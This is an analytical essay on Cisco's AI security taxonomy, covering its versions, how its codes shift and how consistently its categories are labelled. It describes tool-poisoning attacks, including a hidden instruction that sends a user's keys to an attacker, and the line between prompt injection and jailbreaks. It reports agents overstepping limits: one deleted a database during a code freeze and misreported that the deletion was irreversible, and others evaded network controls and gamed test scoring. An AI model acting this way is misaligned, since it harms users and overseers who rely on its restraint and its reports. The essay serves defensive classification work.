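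The "No" for agents and tools was too harsh even when Cisco published it. Three months earlier, MITRE had added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to steal data. Zenity, the security company that worked with MITRE on the update, counts 14 new techniques and subtechniques. These mostly concern one agent and its tools, so Cisco could fairly have given ATLAS a "Partial" for having little on groups of agents working together. Chang still repeated the "No" in February 2026.

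It is now out of date. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers who tamper with an agent's tools to gain lasting influence over it, and MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* treats such tools as a way into the supply chain. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and subtechniques from the latest phase of ATLAS work, which included wider coverage of agents. OWASP's separate top ten for agentic applications covers hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Chang and colleagues discuss that list in their appendix, and "Partial" seems a fair rating for it.

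Researchers outside Cisco have found some similar gaps. *MCP-38* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, and finds that existing frameworks have no precise terms for some of its threats. For example, one attack exploits the way a model chooses a tool by reading a description in ordinary language. The term "prompt injection" is too vague to help a defender choose a countermeasure to this attack. This supports Cisco's case for more detailed categories, but not its perfect score.

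*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a filter for AI agents and an accompanying taxonomy, gives a more informative self-assessment. It counts matches item by item and reports that the taxonomy covers eight of the ten risks in OWASP's list for language models and six of the ten in its list for agents. It also lists gaps, including failures that spread from agent to agent, supply chain problems and misinformation caused by hallucination. A buyer can check these figures against OWASP's lists and see which risks will need another product.

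## What Cisco's framework kept, added and changed

The framework that replaced the January 2025 table has four levels, which run from an attacker's goals down to the details of the attack. In version 1, from December 2025, Chang and colleagues list attackers' objectives, techniques for achieving them and subtechniques, which are specific variants of a technique. They left the fourth level, procedures, empty because the exact tools and code that attackers use change too quickly to catalogue.

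One of the objectives is OB-012, "Action-Space and Integration Abuse", which concerns the tools and systems that a model can operate. It includes the technique AITech-12.1, "Tool Exploitation", which has a subtechnique called AISubtech-12.1.2, "Tool Poisoning". Chang's slides show a Cisco scanner applying the "Tool Poisoning" label to a tool called "repo_search". The tool's description contained a hidden instruction that might have led an agent to read the user's private login keys and send them to an attacker's website.

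The scanner also reported the objective as "agentic supply chain compromise", which is closer to the name of OB-009 than to that of OB-012, the objective that the code leads to. This may be deliberate, since Chang and colleagues allow a technique to serve several objectives.

The published totals of 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques depend on a misnumbered entry. The appendix has 39 techniques and 111 subtechniques that are properly numbered, plus "AITech-10.2.1: Model Inversion", which combines a technique's prefix with a subtechnique's number. The appendix matches the published totals only if this entry is counted as both a technique and a subtechnique.

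### Descent from the older taxonomy

Cisco calls the framework a "reimagined AI security taxonomy", which implies that it reworks an earlier one. Chang and colleagues never mention Robust Intelligence in their report. Their bibliography lists the taxonomy's web page under Cisco's name and dates it to 2024, a year before version 1 came out. The date could be a mistake, or it could be left over from the older taxonomy.

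The connection is still clear from the shared web address and some of the same people. Chang's slides list Robust Intelligence among her team's former employers. Cisco credits Konstantin Berlin with helping on version 2 and says he joined through the acquisition, after designing much of the system behind AI Firewall.

The wording also suggests that Version 1 drew on Robust Intelligence's taxonomy. Both include "Cost Harvesting / Repurposing" and list "Code Detection", the name of a defence, among the threats. Two people compiling lists independently might both include hate speech, but they would be unlikely to share these two entries.

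### Old entries in new places

Version 1 kept most of the January 2025 entries, though it moved many of them.

| January 2025 entry | Version 1 |
|---|---|
| The 12 safety harms | All kept, joined by child abuse, animal abuse, terrorism and weapons |
| Meta prompt extraction | "Prompt/Meta Extraction", under data privacy violations |
| Cost harvesting / repurposing | Same name, under availability abuse |
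| Hallucinations | "Hallucinations / Misinformation", under harmful content |
| SQL injection; command execution; cross-site scripting | One shared subtechnique, under supply chain compromise |
| Targeted poisoning | No entry of its own |
| Off-topic | No entry |

Cisco's framework dropped the relevancy type and its "off-topic" entry. A bank's chatbot that talks about football therefore fits no obvious category, unless what it says is false or harmful. Version 1 sorts the other two relevancy entries much as Robust Intelligence had when it was selling AI Firewall, with hallucination under "Integrity Compromise" and cost harvesting under availability.

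The new place for SQL injection is hard to justify, because a customer can trick a shop's assistant into retrieving everyone's orders even if the shop's suppliers have done nothing wrong. SQL injection would fit better under Tool Exploitation. On the other hand, version 1 restored membership inference and model backdoors, two risks from the 2024 page that had no row in the January 2025 table.

Most of the new material concerns agents and the connections between them. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool, but with a higher priority. Agents that call the tool by name then reach the attacker's version. Other new entries cover instructions hidden in images, audio or video; false signals sent to sensors; and unauthorized financial, legal or medical advice.

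Separate lists cover 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and 22 to the supply chain in more detail. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* mentions a third list of 17 threats to A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other.

### New definitions of security and safety

Chang and colleagues define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from "unauthorized use, availability attacks, and integrity compromise". Accountability is the main addition. When a company gives an agent its employees' permissions, people need to see, audit and control what the agent does with them. Robust Intelligence's definition put sensitive data first. The new one does not mention data, although Chang and colleagues say they drew on the traditional principle of confidentiality.

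Cisco's framework redefines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems "behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". The new definition covers the bot that a developer builds to spread propaganda, which fitted neither of the old definitions.

The new definition of safety is harder to apply, however, because people disagree about what is fair and which human values matter, whereas an investigator can often find out what a designer intended. The two definitions also overlap on transparency, which Chang and colleagues both include in safety and require for accountability, so an agent that hides its mistakes meets neither definition.

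### Objectives without an attacker

Chang and colleagues define objectives as the goals or motives behind adversarial activity. This definition suits model theft but not OB-015, "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", because a chatbot can invent a court case without an attacker. OB-015 has a single technique, which contains all 25 categories of harmful content, and these are included in the 112 subtechniques. The category "Animal Abuse", for example, is a subject of harmful content rather than a variant of an attack method.

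The content categories would make more sense as a second list to combine with the attacks, and Chang and colleagues recommend using them that way. They suggest testing whether various jailbreak methods can produce each type of content. With version 1's five jailbreak subtechniques, that makes 125 combinations. A tester who worked through the 112 codes one at a time could try a jailbreak and separately ask for hate speech, without testing whether the jailbreak produces hate speech.

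Some other objectives are really methods. OB-003, "Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation", has the same name as its only technique, and attackers usually impersonate someone to achieve another goal.

Even within the report, some codes have different names in the main text and the appendix. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text but "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix, and OB-005 changes from "System Manipulation" to "Persistence". Chang and colleagues cite OB-005 as relevant to the EU AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the inconsistency could mislead a compliance officer. Someone who looks up the code will find only tampering with an agent's memory or profile.

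Chang's slides from February 2026 contain more conflicts. A table for one scanner uses 9.1.3 for code obfuscation, while a table for another uses it for unauthorized network access, which matches the report.

### The boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaks

The taxonomy has switched three times between separating jailbreaks from prompt injection and grouping them together. On the 2024 page, Robust Intelligence gave jailbreaks their own entry, with an ATLAS code different from those for prompt injection. The January 2025 table merged the two. Version 1 separated them again, as Goal Hijacking (OB-001) and Jailbreak (OB-002). In September 2026, version 2 put both under Goal Hijacking.

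Jailbreaks and injections differ in simple cases. A forbidden request presented as fiction is a jailbreak, but it may not contradict any of the developer's instructions. The hidden line in a CV is an injection, but it contains no request that a model would normally refuse. A message telling a bank's chatbot to ignore its instructions and explain money laundering is both a jailbreak and an injection.

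Cisco says the distinction was hard to apply in practice. Many techniques work for both kinds of attack, and five researchers asked to classify the hardest examples would probably disagree. Making detectors choose between the two categories led to worse labels and less reliable detection. Version 2 still distinguishes attacks at lower levels by where the input came from and which defences apply. This distinction is often more useful to defenders, who need to check documents for hidden instructions and user input for direct attacks.

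Version 1 supports Cisco's argument. Its description of direct prompt injection included bypassing safety constraints, which is what a jailbreak does. Both objectives also had subtechniques for obfuscation and for attacks involving several agents. However, Cisco has published no figures on how often its researchers disagreed, and its explanation of the merger omits the earlier attempt at one in the January 2025 table.

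### When an agent goes wrong by itself

The merger freed the code OB-002, and Cisco reused it for a new objective, Agentic Autonomy Failures, which has three techniques and eight subtechniques. In excessive agency, an agent goes beyond its authority, for instance by skipping a required approval. In goal drift, it moves away from its original goal, perhaps by adding work nobody asked for. In reward hacking, it makes its work look successful without doing it properly, for example by gaming a metric.

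Cisco's main example is from July 2025, when an AI coding agent deleted a production database. The agent's users had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco classifies this as excessive agency because the agent ignored a stop condition and no attacker was involved.

Cisco places an incident under this objective if the agent diverged "without an identifiable external instruction". If a poisoned document had told the coding agent to delete the database, Cisco would have classified the incident as goal hijacking. The distinction helps in choosing a defense. Filtering documents might have stopped a hijacking, but stopping this agent would have required something else, such as removing its permission to delete the database.

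The word "identifiable" makes the label depend on the quality of the evidence. If the logs are incomplete, investigators may not find the poisoned document and may conclude that the agent drifted on its own. Under Cisco's wording, a case also counts as goal hijacking if "a user" introduced the new direction. Taken literally, this would include a customer who changes her mind halfway through a task, which Cisco presumably did not intend.

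The three techniques overlap as well. Cisco classifies the gradual erosion of stop conditions during a long session as goal drift, but it classifies the coding agent's disregard of a stop condition as excessive agency. The distinction seems to depend on whether the rule weakens over time or the agent breaks it outright.

An incident can fit two categories in Cisco's framework. Cisco classifies one that OpenAI reported in July 2026 as both reward hacking and excessive agency. According to Cisco, OpenAI reported that agents running with reduced safeguards had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, got around network controls and compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent reviewers found that many of the agents recognized this as out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the scoring of ExploitGym, the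 test they were taking.

Cisco has written detailed rules, which it calls constitutions, for all three techniques. They require a labeller to consider the agent's whole course of action instead of a single message. An agent that briefly strays and corrects itself is treated differently from one that carries on, but gets no credit for self-correction if a user had to step in. Fully restoring a deleted database may remove a label based on the outcome, but the violation of authority stays on record.

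The new objective brings back some of what the 2024 page called misalignment. It also makes the word "objective" fit even less well, because two of version 2's objectives now require no attacker.

OWASP also lists a risk called "excessive agency", which is LLM03 in the 2026 edition according to Meiri's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (2026). OWASP uses the term for an application that has too much power to act, while Cisco uses it for an agent that exceeds its authority. The coding agent arguably fits both, since it had the power to delete the database during a freeze and did so.

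### Codes that need a version number

In version 1, OB-002 and AITech-2.1 both meant jailbreak. In version 2, OB-002 means Agentic Autonomy Failures and AITech-2.1 means excessive agency. Suppose a company recorded 40 jailbreaks under AITech-2.1 in the spring of 2026 and two cases of excessive agency under the same code that autumn. A chart of the year's incidents by code would appear to show one problem falling from 40 cases to two, even though the two counts cover different problems.

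Cisco could have avoided this ambiguity by retiring OB-002 and calling the new objective OB-020. Instead, every label needs a version number, including those in older reports and slides that people still use. OB-002 needs particular care because one passage of the version 1 report gives it a third meaning, data theft.

### Use inside and outside Cisco

Cisco uses the framework widely in its own products. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reported at the launch that Cisco was mapping AI Defense to it. Cisco's free scanners for MCP servers and agent skills (packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent) label their findings with the framework's codes. Cisco's *The Domains and Organizational Functions of AI Security* introduces a later paper that builds on the framework.

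The clearest use of the framework beyond Cisco's own work is in the AIUC-1 standard. Chang, Hyrum Anderson (formerly Robust Intelligence's chief technology officer) and colleagues announced that AIUC-1 would incorporate the framework's risks and promised a document matching them to the standard's requirements. Cisco became a technical contributor to AIUC-1 in the same announcement, so this is adoption by a partner.

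Independent researchers seem to have taken less notice of Cisco's framework. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which presents a system for tracking threats to MCP, reviews ATLAS, two OWASP lists and other frameworks, but not Cisco's. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes its own threat taxonomy and checks it against OWASP's list and STRIDE, an older method for classifying security threats. In April 2025, Microsoft published its own list of the ways agents fail, which it revised in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Cisco's categories have not become the common language that Cisco wanted, though this doesn't show that they are bad.

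The main outside criticism was about the framework's usefulness. *Cisco Reveals Security and Safety Framework for Enterprise AI Readiness* (Roche, 2025) quotes the analyst Tim Banting, who thought Cisco had identified the right threats but said that "the framework remains conceptual". He wanted to know how companies should enforce customers' consent, where they should keep data and what evidence they could show regulators. A threat taxonomy need not answer all of these customer service concerns, but Chang and colleagues admit that version 1 did not fully match its objectives to controls.

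### Tests of whether labellers agree

The January 2025 table defined harassment as "Aggressive pressure or intimidation." Cisco's constitution for harassment is more than 300 lines long, with rules for cases such as criticism of public figures. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested whether this extra detail makes labels more consistent.

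In one experiment, three people and three language models read the same constitutions and labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They judged whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm. The table shows how often each group was not unanimous.

| Category | People, per 1,000 conversations | Models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
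| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

People did much worse on non-violent crime, partly because the categories overlap. They tended to choose only one label, such as financial harm, even though the rules allowed several. The models evaluated each category separately, so the overlap didn't lead them to pick only one.

A second experiment compared the constitutions with paragraph-length definitions on real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. The largest improvement was in harassment. When judging intent, GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with Opus 4.6 on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph-length definition and 0.4 with the constitution.

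Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove accuracy. The harassment constitution's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.47 to 0.65 out of a possible 1 after revisions. Some samples were also small, with as few as 16 positive cases of harassment.

Berlin and Swanda also scored the user's intent separately from the content of the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message and the model refuses, the intent is harmful but the content is not. If a shop's AI assistant insults a customer who only asked about a parcel, only the content is harmful. Separate scores handle the insult better than the old mapping to prompt injection did.

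The study covers only three content categories. It does not test the boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaks, or any of the new agentic failures. In a post about the study, Cisco conceded that existing taxonomies, "ours among them", lacked sufficiently precise definitions of many techniques, including jailbreaks. Berlin and Swanda did not release the constitutions because the documents contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour. Outside researchers can write their own in the same format, but cannot check whether they would apply Cisco's rules the way Cisco does.
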